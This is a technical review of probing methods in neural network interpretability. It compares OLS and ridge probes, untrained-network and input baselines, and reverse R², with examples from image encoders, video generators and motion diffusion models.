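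The Llama result depends heavily on the number of prompts. For an OLS probe with d weights and n training examples, a standard approximation gives a training loss of s²(1 − d/n) and a loss on new data of s²n/(n − d), where s² is the error of the best possible linear probe. The training loss of 0.0671 on all 8,000 prompts implies an s² of about 0.14. For the 6,400 training prompts in the split, the formulas then predict a training loss of 0.05 and a loss of 0.38 on new data, which are the values Emneby and colleagues report.

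By the same formula, OLS would match the ridge probe's held-out loss of 0.28 with about 8,000 training prompts, and would beat it with more. So OLS did worse than ridge on held-out data for Llama because there were fewer than two prompts per activation coordinate. The estimate also suggests that the low-variance components contain some real information about birth year, since the best linear probe would reach an R² of about 0.86 on new data, compared with 0.72 for the ridge probe.

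Choosing λ by held-out R², as Gurnee and Tegmark did for their language-model probes, removes covariances that fail to recur on new data but keeps those that recur without affecting the output. With enough data, it will give a large weight even to a very low-variance component that has no effect on the output. Choosing λ by intervention loss penalises that weight because it turns the direction away from components that do affect the output. The two criteria clearly disagree on Mess3, but how much they disagree on Llama is unknown because Emneby and colleagues do not report which λ held-out prediction would have selected or how well that probe steers. The direct evidence for their advice to choose λ by intervention effect rather than ordinary cross-validation therefore comes only from Mess3.

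### Possible artefacts and limits

One principal component of the Mess3 activations, with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸, holds 91.5% of the OLS probe's squared weight. Rounding error is a plausible source of this variance. The activations come from the network's final LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the 64 coordinates from each of them before rescaling. In exact arithmetic, the activations therefore cannot vary along one direction. Finite-precision arithmetic leaves a small residue there, and the component's standard deviation of about 10⁻⁹ is roughly the size that residue might be. Emneby and colleagues take no position on where the small covariances come from.

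However, rounding would not explain the whole failure. The other 8.5% of the squared weight accounts for nearly all the variance along the OLS direction. Removing the suspect component and rescaling the rest to length one would raise that variance only to about 0.00000014. The variance along the ridge direction is 5.10, tens of millions of times larger. The restricted DAS search also covered the next six components and found no effective direction among them. Refitting the probe before the LayerNorm, where Shai and colleagues ran their main regression, would avoid the forced zero and give a cleaner test.

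The selection of λ also favours ridge. Emneby and colleagues chose λ for the lowest intervention loss and then reported that same loss, without a separate test set. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) scores DAS on interventions held out from training. Emneby and colleagues also chose layer 8 because ridge probes, each with its own best λ, worked best there, and they did not search for the layer where OLS works best. Choosing among a dozen penalties is unlikely to produce a fall from 13.7 to 7.1 by luck, but it could affect the small gap between ridge and DAS.

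A loss of 7.1 is also hard to interpret. If every interchange moved the expected decade the same fraction of the way to the source's decade, that fraction would be 28%. The average movement could be larger if the results are scattered. But an edit that sent every output to the average decade, regardless of the source, would also score about 7, assuming that the pairs are independent and the model's expected decades vary about as much as the true ones. Emneby and colleagues plot the actual shift against the correct one for 400 interchanges and judge the ridge probe mostly faithful, but the averaging edit would also produce a rising line in that plot, with a slope of about one half. Varying the source while holding the base fixed would show whether the edit moves outputs toward the source's decade or only toward the average.

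DAS can also mislead. Geiger and colleagues found that it could manipulate the outputs of untrained networks with very wide hidden layers. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how this can happen in a trained network. Suppose one direction varies with the target but does not affect the output, and another could affect the output but normally stays constant. An interchange along their sum uses the variation in the first direction to move the activation along the second, which activates a pathway that the network does not normally use. They argue that this is less likely in the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, which is where Emneby and colleagues intervene.

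The agreement between ridge and DAS is some evidence against such an artefact, since the ridge probes were never fitted to interventions. This evidence is weaker on Mess3 than on Llama because only a linear map and a conversion to probabilities separate the Mess3 activations from the output. A direction near the covariance direction is therefore almost certain to have a large average effect when the output correlates with the target. The next-symbol probabilities in Mess3 also determine the belief exactly, so the experiment can't distinguish a network that uses beliefs from one that represents only its next prediction. Shai and colleagues also studied a process in which many beliefs imply the same next prediction, and steering on that process could distinguish the two networks.

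Llama-2-7B is the only language model in the study, and its birth-year direction may not be specific to birth years. When Heinzerling and Inui pushed this model along a direction for one quantity, the size of the push had an average rank correlation of 0.65 with the model's answers about that quantity and 0.53 with its answers about other quantities. They suggest that the model may use a general small-to-large direction for different quantities. An interchange that changes the decade correctly does not rule this out, and Emneby and colleagues do not report what else their interchanges changed.

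### A molecular study that prefers OLS

Elabid, Brzoza and colleagues (2026), in *Molecules Meet Language*, recommend OLS over ridge for steering. They trained a network to compress a molecule's text notation into 256 numbers, called its latent code, and to reconstruct the molecule from them. They fitted OLS probes from the codes to properties that standard chemistry software calculates, such as polar surface area. For each of 50 molecules, they moved the code up to 150 units either way along the probe direction, decoded the result and recalculated the property. Six properties, including polar surface area and estimated solubility in fat, rose fairly steadily along their directions.

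They prefer OLS because they use the weight vector as a direction for changing molecules as well as for prediction, and a penalty can shrink that vector or rotate it away from the least-squares solution. They therefore treat ridge as better for reading a property and OLS as cleaner for steering.

The shrinking makes no difference, because they scale each direction to length one before using it. The rotation is a drawback only if the OLS direction was better to begin with, which they do not test. They compare the two probes only by R², which averages 0.741 for ridge and 0.707 for OLS, and report no steering with ridge directions. Even that difference in R² probably does not come from the penalty. With 635,522 training molecules and 256 coordinates, sampling noise should lower the R² of OLS by only about 0.0001, so a penalty could not raise it by 0.034, and something else must have differed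 between the two sets of fits.

The two studies give opposite advice, but their results do not conflict. Emneby and colleagues had about two prompts per coordinate on Llama. Elabid and colleagues had about 2,500 molecules per coordinate, so sampling noise should have little influence on their OLS directions. Refitting on resampled data gave almost the same directions for nearly all properties. A large dataset does not guarantee a useful direction, because OLS can fail even without sampling noise, as it does on Mess3. Still, OLS may well have found useful directions for the molecular properties.

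The interventions also differ in size. Training pulls the latent codes towards a distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. If the codes follow that distribution, an interchange would typically move them by one or two units, whereas the molecular study moved them by 150. A push that large could change the molecule even along a direction in which real codes barely vary, and interchanges fail along such directions. To find out whether ridge or OLS steers molecules better, one would have to move the same molecules along both directions, over distances that real codes cover.

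## Object positions in image encoders: comparison with untrained networks

A probe can score well on an untrained network, so a trained network's R² needs to be compared with an untrained baseline. The baseline's score depends on the architecture, the observable, and how the analyst sets the ridge penalty.

### Why a random network can score well

A layer with random weights computes many nonlinear functions of its input, called random features. With enough of them, some weighted sum comes close to almost any quantity that varies smoothly with the input, and a linear probe fits such a sum. *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks* proposes this as a way to learn that takes little compute, by drawing K random functions, freezing them and fitting only the weights of their sum. For quantities in a suitable class, the typical error falls in proportion to 1/√K.

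Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, apply the argument to probes. Write ψ_ω(x) for the feature with random parameters ω, and suppose that the observable is an average over all possible features, each with its own weight β(ω):

q(x) = E_ω[β(ω) ψ_ω(x)]

If we draw d features independently at random and average β(ω)ψ_ω(x) over them, we get a linear readout of those features. Its expected value is q(x), and its variance falls as 1/d because the terms are independent. If no feature exceeds B in size and the mean square of β is ρ², the expected squared error is at most B²ρ²/d. With B = 1, ρ = 2 and 768 features, this bound is about 0.005, so an observable with variance 1 would have an expected R² of at least about 0.995.

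The result applies only when the features are bounded and drawn independently, and the observable is an average of them with moderate weights. Even then, it shows only that a good readout exists, and the probe still has to learn that readout from a limited number of examples.

The condition on the weights is the most restrictive, because ρ can be enormous. *On the Approximation Power of Two-Layer Networks of Random ReLUs* (Hsu, Sanford and colleagues, 2021) studies features that take a random weighted sum of the inputs and set negative values to zero. In the worst case, the number of features needed to approximate a function whose steepness stays below a given limit grows exponentially, either with the number of inputs or with the squared ratio of steepness to allowed error, whichever gives the smaller number. *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*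 (2019) shows that random features can need exponentially many neurons, or exponentially large weights, to reproduce a single neuron of this kind, which gradient descent learns easily. *On the Approximation Capabilities of ReLU Neural Networks and Random ReLU Features* (Sun, Gilbert and Tewari, 2018) proves that even when random features approximate two functions well, the composition of those functions can be much harder to approximate. The theory therefore explains how an untrained network can score well, but the score for a particular observable has to be measured.

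Kutluozen and colleagues first compared untrained and trained networks in a simulation. They drew points from a square, turned each point's two coordinates into 256 random cosines, and passed these through a two-layer network with random weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered the coordinates with an R² near 1, as well as it did from a trained network. Random features should do well here because there are only two underlying coordinates.

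### Object positions in DINOv3 and the choice of λ

DINOv3 is a family of image encoders trained on unlabelled pictures. Kutluozen and colleagues tested it on cartoon scenes of four people and two animals, each moving within its own lane. The 12 observables are the horizontal position and depth of each figure. The 10,000 scenes are drawn in two styles, underwater and Wild West. The probes take DINOv3's summary token, a vector of 768 numbers, as input and were trained on half the scenes.

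With the ridge penalty fixed at λ = 1, the average R² was 0.88 for the trained encoder and 0.33 for the same architecture with random weights. When Kutluozen and colleagues chose λ by cross-validation for each network separately, the scores were 0.91 and 0.66. The gap shrank from 0.55 to 0.25, so more than half of the apparent benefit of training came from fixing λ at 1.

This happens because ridge multiplies the OLS weight on each principal component by σ²/(σ² + λ/n), where σ² is the component's variance. With λ = 1 and n = 5,000, λ/n is 0.0002. The untrained features had 14 to 29 times less total variance than the trained ones. A component with a variance of 0.001 keeps 83% of its OLS weight, but with 20 times less variance it keeps only 20%. A penalty that hardly affects the trained network's probe can therefore remove most of the signal from the untrained network's probe. Standardising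 each coordinate would remove the difference in overall scale, but each network would still need its own λ because the two distribute their variance differently over the components.

The remaining gap between trained and untrained versions varies with the encoder. With cross-validated penalties, the untrained baseline rises from 0.45 to 0.66 to 0.74 across the small, base and large DINOv3 models, which have 384, 768 and 1,024 coordinates. The trained scores are 0.86, 0.91 and 0.91, so the gap falls from 0.41 to 0.17. Under the random-features argument, the baseline should rise with width, but width cannot be the only factor, because an untrained CLIP encoder, whose trained version learns by matching images to captions, also has 768 coordinates and scores only 0.45. An untrained ResNet-50, an older type of image network with 2,048 coordinates, scores 0.95, slightly above the trained version's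 0.93.

Training helped most with small objects. At the fixed penalty, the trained DINOv3 scored 0.89 for the people and 0.87 for the animals, while the untrained one scored 0.41 and 0.17. Kutluozen and colleagues report that a gap on the animals remains after they tune the penalty. Results were similar for pictures of a single cartoon face. The untrained network matched the trained one on the face's position, size and skin colour, with R² above 0.85. On the eyes and mouth it reached at most 0.23, against 0.67 to 0.99 after training. A likely reason is that a large object changes many pixels at once, so its position affects most random features, whereas the effect of a small object is hard to distinguish from everything else that varies.

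A linear probe on the raw pixels, with each picture shrunk to 32 × 32, reaches 0.995. So even the trained encoder's score is not evidence that the encoder computed the positions from a form that was harder to read linearly.

### Reverse R² and its ceiling

A probe's R² says nothing about how much of the activation concerns the observable. Kutluozen and colleagues measure this by running the regression in the opposite direction, from the observables to the activations:

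reverse R² = 1 − E‖a − Wq − μ‖² / E‖a − E[a]‖²

Here a is the activation, q is the vector of observables, and W and μ are the best-fitting weights and offset. Reverse R² is the fraction of the activations' total variance that the observables explain linearly. Suppose one activation coordinate equals the observable, and 99 others have the same variance but are unrelated to it. Ordinary R² is then 1 and reverse R² is 0.01.

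Reverse R² has a ceiling below 1. A linear function of r observables can vary in at most r directions of activation space, so it cannot explain more than the share of variance in the r largest principal components. Dividing reverse R² by this ceiling gives the fraction of the attainable variance that the observables explain, which makes different networks easier to compare.

For a single observable, reverse R² equals ‖c‖² divided by the product of the observable's variance and the activations' total variance, where c is the vector of covariances from the small examples. It therefore measures how strongly the activations covary with the observable. In examples A, B and C, reverse R² is 0.33, 0.67 and 0.82, which is 0.38, 0.76 and 0.91 of the ceiling. It is highest in example C, the only one in which the output does not depend on the observable, so a high reverse R² is not evidence that the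 network uses the observable.

In the simulation, all the networks with a width of 1,024 had an ordinary R² of 1.000, but their reverse R² differed. It was 0.99 for a network trained with a strong penalty on its weights, 0.78 for one trained without the penalty, and about 0.2 for a random one. The networks' cosine inputs had a reverse R² of 0.25, so most of the random network's value probably came from its inputs.

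On the cartoon scenes, the base version of DINOv3 had a reverse R² of 0.02 before training (4% of the ceiling) and 0.19 after (31%). Tuning λ barely matters here because the regression has only 12 predictors and thousands of scenes, and changing the protocol moved reverse R² by at most 0.0042. Training clearly increased the share of variance that position explains, but position still leaves most of it unexplained. From the small to the large version of DINOv3, positions become easier to read (ordinary R² rises from 0.86 to 0.91) but explain a smaller share of the variance (reverse R² falls from 0.26 to 0.17).

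### Transfer between visual styles

A probe fitted to underwater scenes may rely on features that track position only in that drawing style. To test for this, Kutluozen and colleagues also fitted probes on one of the two styles and applied them to the other, after subtracting each style's mean activation.

When probes were transferred between the two styles, the average correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.38 in one direction and 0.53 in the other for the trained encoder, compared with 0.07 and 0.10 for untrained ones. The raw transfer R² was −58.8 even for the trained encoder, because activations have different scales in the two styles. After the predictions were rescaled on half of the new scenes, R² was 0.16 and 0.31 for the trained encoder, compared with 0.01 and 0.02 for the untrained ones.

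Kutluozen and colleagues call the contribution of training style-invariant because the trained encoder's lead over the untrained one is about as large across styles as within one. But the trained probe's R² falls from 0.91 within a style to at most 0.31 across styles, so much of the information it uses must be specific to the style. The lead also doesn't hold for every encoder. CLIP's probes transfer with a correlation of 0.34 after training and 0.31 before, and ResNet-50's probes transfer better before training, with a correlation of 0.46 against 0.27 after.

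### Benchmarks on which the untrained network scores higher

Kutluozen and colleagues repeated the comparison on three standard benchmarks (dSprites, 3D Shapes and MPI3D), whose pictures show a single object against a plain background. The observables include position, size and colour. Each cell gives the trained score first and the untrained score second.

| Pictures | Encoder | R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling |
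|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoon scenes | DINOv3, base | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.31 / 0.04 |
| dSprites | DINOv3, base | 0.42 / 0.16 | 0.09 / 0.61 | 0.11 / 0.74 |
| dSprites | CLIP | 0.30 / 0.04 | 0.17 / 0.09 | 0.25 / 0.20 |
| 3D Shapes | DINOv3, base | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.11 / 0.67 | 0.15 / 0.72 |
| 3D Shapes | CLIP | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.15 / 0.90 | 0.25 / 0.91 |
| 3D Shapes | ResNet-50 | 0.88 / 0.99 | 0.08 / 0.39 | 0.13 / 0.40 |
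| MPI3D | DINOv3, base | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.19 / 0.40 | 0.53 / 0.42 |
| MPI3D | CLIP | 0.76 / 0.51 | 0.14 / 0.09 | 0.41 / 0.09 |

On dSprites, training more than doubles DINOv3's R² but reduces its reverse R² from 0.61 to 0.09. On 3D Shapes, training leaves the R² of DINOv3 and CLIP almost unchanged and lowers that of ResNet-50. All three networks have a higher reverse R² on this dataset when untrained. On MPI3D, whether the trained or untrained DINOv3 scores higher depends on whether one divides the scores by the ceiling.

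Much of this is due to the images themselves. When a single object stands against a plain background, its position, size and colour account for most of the variation between pixels. The raw pixels of 3D Shapes have a reverse R² of 0.84, compared with 0.17 for the cartoon scenes. An untrained network whose activations stay close to its input can therefore have a high reverse R² too. Training adds information about many other things, so the observables' share of the variance falls.

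Reverse R² also depends on how the analyst encodes the observables. For DINOv3 on 3D Shapes, the trained network's reverse R² is 0.56 lower than the untrained network's when cyclic quantities such as hue are encoded as a sine and a cosine. It is 0.08 higher when every quantity is encoded as a single number, and 0.09 lower when unordered categories are included. The sign of the difference depends on the encoding in two of the six pairings of DINOv3 or CLIP with a benchmark. Every reverse R² should therefore be reported with the exact list of observables and their encoding.

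Training a network to maximise a quantity does not always improve a probe's score for that quantity. A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025), in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, probed a network trained to build molecules step by step, with a standard measure of drug-likeness as its reward. A randomly initialised network of the same architecture matched the trained one to within 0.005 on drug-likeness and did essentially as well on every other property they probed. They conclude that these properties are readable because of the architecture and the atom descriptions it takes as input. The probe's score is therefore not evidence that the trained network learned to seek drug-like molecules, though it may well have done so.

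### A video generator with its weights reset

Jain and Wu (2026), in *RIGIDBENCH*, compared Wan 2.2, a video generator with 5 billion parameters, with an untrained baseline. They simulated 5,000 clips of everyday objects that fall, bounce, roll and collide. They then added five levels of noise to the compressed clips and recorded Wan's activations after each of its 30 blocks. They averaged the activations of the tokens inside the simulator's outline of each object to get one vector of 3,072 numbers per object and time slot.

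The comparison uses probes fitted to three versions of the network: one with random weights, the released model, and a copy fine-tuned on the same clips. Some probes are linear and others are small neural networks with 64 hidden units. The scores are averages over all blocks and noise levels.

| Network | Position, linear (R²) | Position, neural (R²) | Contact, linear (AUC) | Contact, neural (AUC) |
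|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.388 | 0.769 | 0.696 | 0.766 |
| Released model | 0.709 | 0.878 | 0.799 | 0.816 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.785 | 0.924 | 0.837 | 0.864 |

The position columns give R². Contact is a yes-or-no quantity, whether the object is touching anything, so its columns give the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen moment with contact above one without, so guessing scores 0.5. The random network's 0.696 for contact is therefore less impressive than an R² of 0.696 would be, and position and contact scores are not directly comparable.

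Pretraining raises the linear probe's position score by 0.32 but the neural probe's by only 0.11. So a small neural network could already extract most of the information about position before training, and training made it easier to read linearly. Jain and Wu attribute the random network's score to the compressed video and the layout of the tokens, since they reset only the generator's weights and kept the trained compressor. Pooling may also contribute, because it selects tokens by the object's true position, so any trace of a token's location in its activation also indicates where the object is.

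Jain and Wu also refitted every probe after shuffling its training labels. Across the three networks and both kinds of probe, the average scores were then between −0.011 and −0.003 for R² and between 0.489 and 0.515 for AUC. This rules out a leak between training and test clips that would let a probe succeed without a real relation. The check cannot show whether training the network matters, because the random network also passes it, and its neural probe scores 0.769 for position with unshuffled labels.

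Several details limit the comparison. Jain and Wu used one random initialisation and one seed. They trained their linear probes by gradient descent, for 20 passes over the data at a single learning rate, rather than by ridge regression. Gradient descent learns slowly from low-variance components, so stopping it after a fixed number of passes acts somewhat like a fixed penalty and could disadvantage the random network, as λ = 1 did for DINOv3. The same procedure gave the released model an average R² of −14.96 for velocity, whereas a ridge probe with a well-chosen λ should score no worse than about 0, because it can shrink its predictions to the mean. The linear margin of 0.32 may therefore overstate the effect of pretraining. The fine-tuned network was also scored on clips it had seen in fine-tuning, including those in the probe's test set.

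### How to make the comparison fair

An untrained baseline should differ from the trained network only in its weights. That requires the following:

1. Use the same architecture, with the initialisation that training would have started from. Report what happens to stored statistics, such as the running averages in ResNet-50's normalisation layers, which an untrained network has never updated.
2. Read the same layer, pool the tokens in the same way and use the same training and test clips. If the analyst searches for the trained network's best layer, the untrained network should get the same search, because its best layer may be a different one.
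3. Choose λ separately for each network, from the same wide range of values and by cross-validation within the training data. If the best λ lies at the edge of the range, widen the range.
4. Repeat the baseline with several random initialisations, since a single one may be unusually good or bad.
5. Report an interval for the difference between the scores as well as the scores themselves.

A paired bootstrap gives the interval for the difference between the two networks' probe scores. The analyst draws test scenes with replacement, scores both networks' probes on them, and records the difference. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. Scenes that are hard for one network are often hard for the other, and using the same scenes for both cancels this shared difficulty. If there are several untrained networks, the analyst also picks among them at random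 for each draw.

Kutluozen and colleagues compared the reverse R² of trained DINOv3 with that of five untrained initialisations. The trained encoder scored higher by 0.187 in the underwater style (interval 0.182 to 0.191) and by 0.143 in the Western style (interval 0.139 to 0.148). The cross-validated baseline of 0.66 for ordinary R² comes from a single initialisation.

A narrow interval reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of scenes and random weights. Changing the method for setting λ moved the difference in ordinary R² by 0.30, far more than the width of any of these intervals, and a bootstrap at λ = 1 would not have shown this.

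### From a margin to evidence of use

If a linear probe predicts the observable better from the trained network than from the untrained one in a fair comparison, training made the observable easier for the probe to read at that layer, on that kind of data. This doesn't establish that the network computes the observable (see the first section) or that later layers use it. An encoder could make an animal's position easier to read as a side effect of learning to recognise the animal.

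A trained network may also use an observable without scoring higher than the untrained network, because the observable may already have been fully readable before training. Neither score depends on what the network's later layers do with the activations, so the difference between the scores doesn't depend on it either.

Jain and Wu therefore tested separately whether the model uses this position information. In the released Wan model, they repeatedly fitted ridge probes for position and removed the probes' directions until the training R² fell below 0.05 or they had done 30 rounds. This removed 34 of the 3,072 dimensions on average. When they deleted these dimensions from the activations while the model was denoising a clip, its error rose by 0.602. The error rose by 0.012 when they deleted the same number of random directions, and by 0.023 when they removed the same amount of variance along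 high-variance directions.

The released model clearly depends on something in those dimensions, and the controls show that neither their number nor their variance explains this. But Jain and Wu deleted the dimensions from every token, including background tokens, and measured the error over the whole picture. The dimensions may also carry information about the scene's layout that the model needs to draw everything else. A more specific test would be an interchange, which would copy in the position components from a clip where the object is elsewhere and check whether the generated object moves there.

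## Motion and gravity in video generators: comparison with the input

Studies that probe video generators need an input baseline, in which the same probe is fitted to the network's input, as well as a baseline from an untrained network. The input baseline is needed because researchers usually feed the generator a clip of the motion that the probe has to predict.

### What the generator receives

A video diffusion model learns to recover real videos from noisy versions, and generates a clip by starting from pure noise. It works on a latent, which is a smaller array of numbers that represents the clip. A separate trained compressor converts clips to latents and back. Kneifl and colleagues tested Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0, whose compressors turn 81 video frames into 21 latent frames. The first latent frame covers one video frame, and each of the others covers four.

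To probe the models, they compressed a simulated clip into a latent, mixed in noise, ran the network once and recorded the activations. The noise level is given as the ratio of latent to noise in decibels. At 0 dB the two are equally strong, and at −40 dB the latent's amplitude is about 1% of the noise's. The network also received the clean first frame and an empty text prompt.

Besides the rolling ball, they simulated 200 clips of two balls colliding and 200 of a thrown ball. Gravity in the throws ranges from 0.14 to 0.26 m/s², roughly 2% of Earth's, so the ball stays in the air for the whole clip.

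The input baseline is a ridge probe of the same kind, fitted to the noised latent joined to the latent of the first frame. Both latents were averaged over the same disk around the ball as the activations. The table gives R² at 0 dB, first for the activations (averaged over ten blocks of layers) and then for the input.

| Observable | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, rolling | 0.98 / 0.84 | 0.98 / 0.85 | 0.91 / 0.78 |
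| Heading (x), rolling | 0.99 / 0.92 | 0.99 / 0.74 | 0.87 / 0.88 |
| Radius, rolling | 0.99 / 0.31 | 0.97 / 0.41 | 0.95 / 0.58 |
| Total momentum, collision | 0.74 / 0.50 | 0.76 / 0.22 | 0.58 / 0.59 |
| Approach angle, collision | 0.54 / −0.05 | 0.33 / 0.02 | 0.03 / 0.05 |
| Gravity, throw | 0.92 / 0.27 | 0.90 / 0.21 | 0.61 / 0.30 |
| Launch angle, throw | 0.95 / 0.26 | 0.92 / 0.34 | 0.83 / 0.18 |

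The advantage of activation probes over input probes depends on the noise level. At −40 dB, input probes are at chance for every observable, while probes on the activations of Wan and CogVideoX already predict the rolling ball's speed and heading well. As the noise decreases, the input probes catch up on speed and heading but not on gravity or launch angle, where the activation probes still lead by 0.40 to 0.69 at the lowest noise level. Kneifl and colleagues conclude that, during denoising, the transformer constructs information that its input does not carry.

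### Why a margin over the input is not new information

Let x be everything the network receives and a = F(x) the activation at some layer. The layers involve no randomness once x is fixed, so the probe's prediction w·F(x) + b is a function of x. Running the layers and then applying the probe is therefore a readout of the input, and it has the same R² as the probe on the activations.

Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, states the limit in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

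I(q; a) ≤ I(q; x)

Since the added noise is independent of the ball's motion, no layer can contain more information about gravity than the clean latent and the prompt do together. The input probe scores lower than the layer probes because it can only take weighted sums of the time-averaged input, whereas the network combines the frames before the analyst averages over time.

The averaging can remove information that a probe needs to recover gravity. For example, a ball thrown upwards at 0.30 m/s under gravity of 0.20 m/s² is 0, 0.20 and 0.20 m above its starting point after 0, 1 and 2 seconds. With a launch speed of 0.35 m/s and gravity of 0.26 m/s², the heights are 0, 0.22 and 0.18 m. A linear probe that receives all three heights recovers gravity exactly, as twice the middle height minus the other two. A probe that receives only the average height gives the same estimate for both throws,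 because the average is 0.133 m in each.

The ball's radius is a useful check on the real data because it is visible in the clean first frame, so the network doesn't need to compute it. Yet on Wan, the probe on the activations scores 0.68 higher than the probe on the input. Averaging over all tokens instead of the disk raises the input probe's score from 0.31 to 0.94 and shrinks the margin to 0.04. The input probe probably scores low with the disk because Kneifl and colleagues scale the disk to the ball's size. The ball then fills the same share of the disk whatever its radius, and the average loses the most obvious sign of size. A large margin can therefore result from the pooling alone.

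The disk follows the ball's true position even at −40 dB, so it can also add information, as the object outlines may have done for Jain and Wu. To test this, Kneifl and colleagues moved a second disk along the mirror image of the path, away from the ball. Probes on that disk still predicted directional quantities to some extent, and the researchers acknowledge a possible leak. A leak cannot explain all the results, because without any disk Wan's activations still predict speed with a score of 0.78, compared with 0.25 for the input. But the gravity scores without a disk are only 0.13 to 0.23, so the evidence on gravity depends on knowing where the ball is.

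### Gravity from a single latent frame

Kneifl and colleagues also probed gravity from the ball's tokens in one latent frame, using a middle layer at 0 dB. Probing the clean latent gives an R² of 0.07 to 0.12, and probing the activations gives 0.41 to 0.81, depending on the model. They reason that gravity is a second derivative of position and can't be determined from a single frame, so the network must have combined information from several frames.

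That would follow for arbitrary throws, but the simulated launches are too similar. Let h be the ball's height at time t, u its upward velocity, h₀ its starting height and g gravity. Then

h − ut = h₀ + ½gt²

The starting heights vary only between 0.80 and 0.90 m. If the launch settings are drawn independently, the left-hand side therefore predicts gravity with an R² of about 0.74 halfway through the clip and about 0.98 near the end. The height alone gives an R² of about 0.20 halfway and 0.52 near the end. A latent frame spans several video frames, so it can contain the ball's velocity as well as its position. A probe could thus predict gravity from an activation even if the network never calculates acceleration. Throws from widely varying heights would remove this shortcut.

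The collisions are better evidence that tokens contain information from elsewhere in the clip. Probes on frames before the contact predict a ball's speed after it. They score 80% as high as probes on frames after the contact for Wan, 57% for CogVideoX and 51% for Open-Sora. A ball's speeds before and after contact correlate only weakly (0.22), so the probes are not simply recovering the earlier speed. Each token can receive information from every frame, including later ones that show the new speed, so the network need not be predicting the collision.

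### Comparing activations with the model's own estimate

Some researchers go further and claim that a generator's activations contain information about physics that its output does not show. Ghorbani looked for such information in models that generate human movement from text and found very little.

These models suit the question because at every denoising step they estimate the finished motion, and one can calculate the body's balance or rate of fall from that estimate. The network computes the estimate from its activations and the noisy input, so the estimate cannot contain more information than they do. It may contain less, because later layers can discard information. A test for hidden knowledge has to measure how much information, if any, the estimate is missing.

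Ghorbani recorded every layer for 6,000 motions from two versions of MDM and 3,000 from MotionDiffuse. The readouts predicted the physics of the finished motion from a fifth of the way through denoising. One target was dynamic balance, the distance by which the body's centre of mass, adjusted for its velocity, lies inside the area of support under the feet. On the 50-step version of MDM, a ridge probe on the best layer scored 0.838, compared with 0.783 for the balance calculated from the estimate and 0.723 for a ridge probe on the estimate. By these scores, the layers seem to contain more information than the estimate.

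The comparison changed once both sides had equally good readouts. For each side, Ghorbani chose between ridge and a small neural network, tuned on held-out prompts, and also gave the estimate's readout the physical quantities calculated from the estimate. The table shows the results for the 50-step model, with R² for balance and fall rate and AUC for flight (whether the feet are off the ground).

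| Target | Calculated from estimate | Layer, ridge | Estimate, tuned | Layer, tuned | Both, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic balance | 0.784 | 0.850 | 0.889 | 0.863 | 0.889 |
| Flight | 0.876 | 0.977 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| Fall rate of jumps | 0.152 | 0.374 | 0.351 | 0.427 | 0.428 |

Adding the layer does not improve the estimate for balance or flight. To check that the method could detect a gain, Ghorbani planted an artificial signal in the layer, large enough to raise R² for balance by 0.005 if used linearly. The method detected it, with a measured gain of 0.013.

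The fall rate of jumps is an exception. The layer adds 0.077 to R² (95% interval 0.051 to 0.107), and almost as much on the 1000-step version. The gain drops to 0.043 by 40% of denoising and below 0.02 by 60%, so the information appears in the estimate after a delay. On MotionDiffuse the gain is only 0.025, and it disappears in one of two refits.

The amount of training data also affects which method scores higher. With only 25 training prompts, the balance calculated from the estimate scored 0.783 and the tuned layer readout 0.617, because one number needs far less fitting than 512 coordinates. The same effect probably makes the margins of Kneifl and colleagues too small, because they train on 160 clips at a time, and Wan's pooled input has 32 numbers while its activations have far more coordinates than there are clips.

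A probe for gravity can score well just by distinguishing hovering bodies from falling ones. In the first motion dataset, most frames with a measured fall rate (76% and 83% in the two versions of MDM) came from bodies that hovered. A ridge probe scored 0.82 on the fall rate for the 50-step model, mostly by making this distinction. Ghorbani therefore generated extra jumps to test the fall rate separately.

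### A signal in the latent that linear probes missed

*The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) tests whether video generators distinguish possible events from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing. It runs the model's denoising process in reverse, without randomness, to take real videos towards noise, and trains a linear classifier on each block's activations to label the video plausible or implausible. According to Ghorbani, these classifiers succeeded while a linear probe on the clean latent performed at chance, and the paper took this as evidence that the diffusion model constructs the plausibility signal.

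Ghorbani re-examined the latent using 360 videos from the IntPhys benchmark, which has two possible and two impossible versions of each scenario. The score is the share of possible–impossible pairs in which the possible video gets the higher rating. A linear readout of the fully averaged latent scored 52%. The score stayed at or below 55% when the readout kept the time axis, a coarse 4 × 4 grid of the picture, or the signed changes between frames. Replacing the signed changes in the grid with their absolute values raised it to 78%.

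This fixed step helps because a vanishing object may raise the latent's values in one scene and lower them in another. Using the absolute size of a sudden change keeps these opposite signs from cancelling in a weighted sum over scenes. With shuffled labels, the best version of the readout averaged 50%, so the result is not an artefact of fitting.

The transformer may still make plausibility much easier to read. When videos are labeled one at a time, the readout of the latent gets only 62% right, compared with 81% for the activations of a small Wan model, although the 81% is an average over two benchmarks. For video generators, the evidence still supports the claim that the layers make gravity and plausibility readable by a linear probe on pooled tokens, but not the claim that the input lacks them. Whether a video generator's activations contain physics that its unfinished video does not show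 remains open, because Kneifl and colleagues compare the activations only with the input, and the careful comparison with the estimate covers only human motion.

### Transfer to changed scenes

A probe may predict speed from a visual regularity specific to one simulated room. To test for this, Kneifl and colleagues replaced the wooden floor with a checkerboard, the ball with a can, the overhead camera with an oblique one, or the two colliding balls with five. They kept the probe's weights and refitted only a scale and an offset on ten clips from the new scene.

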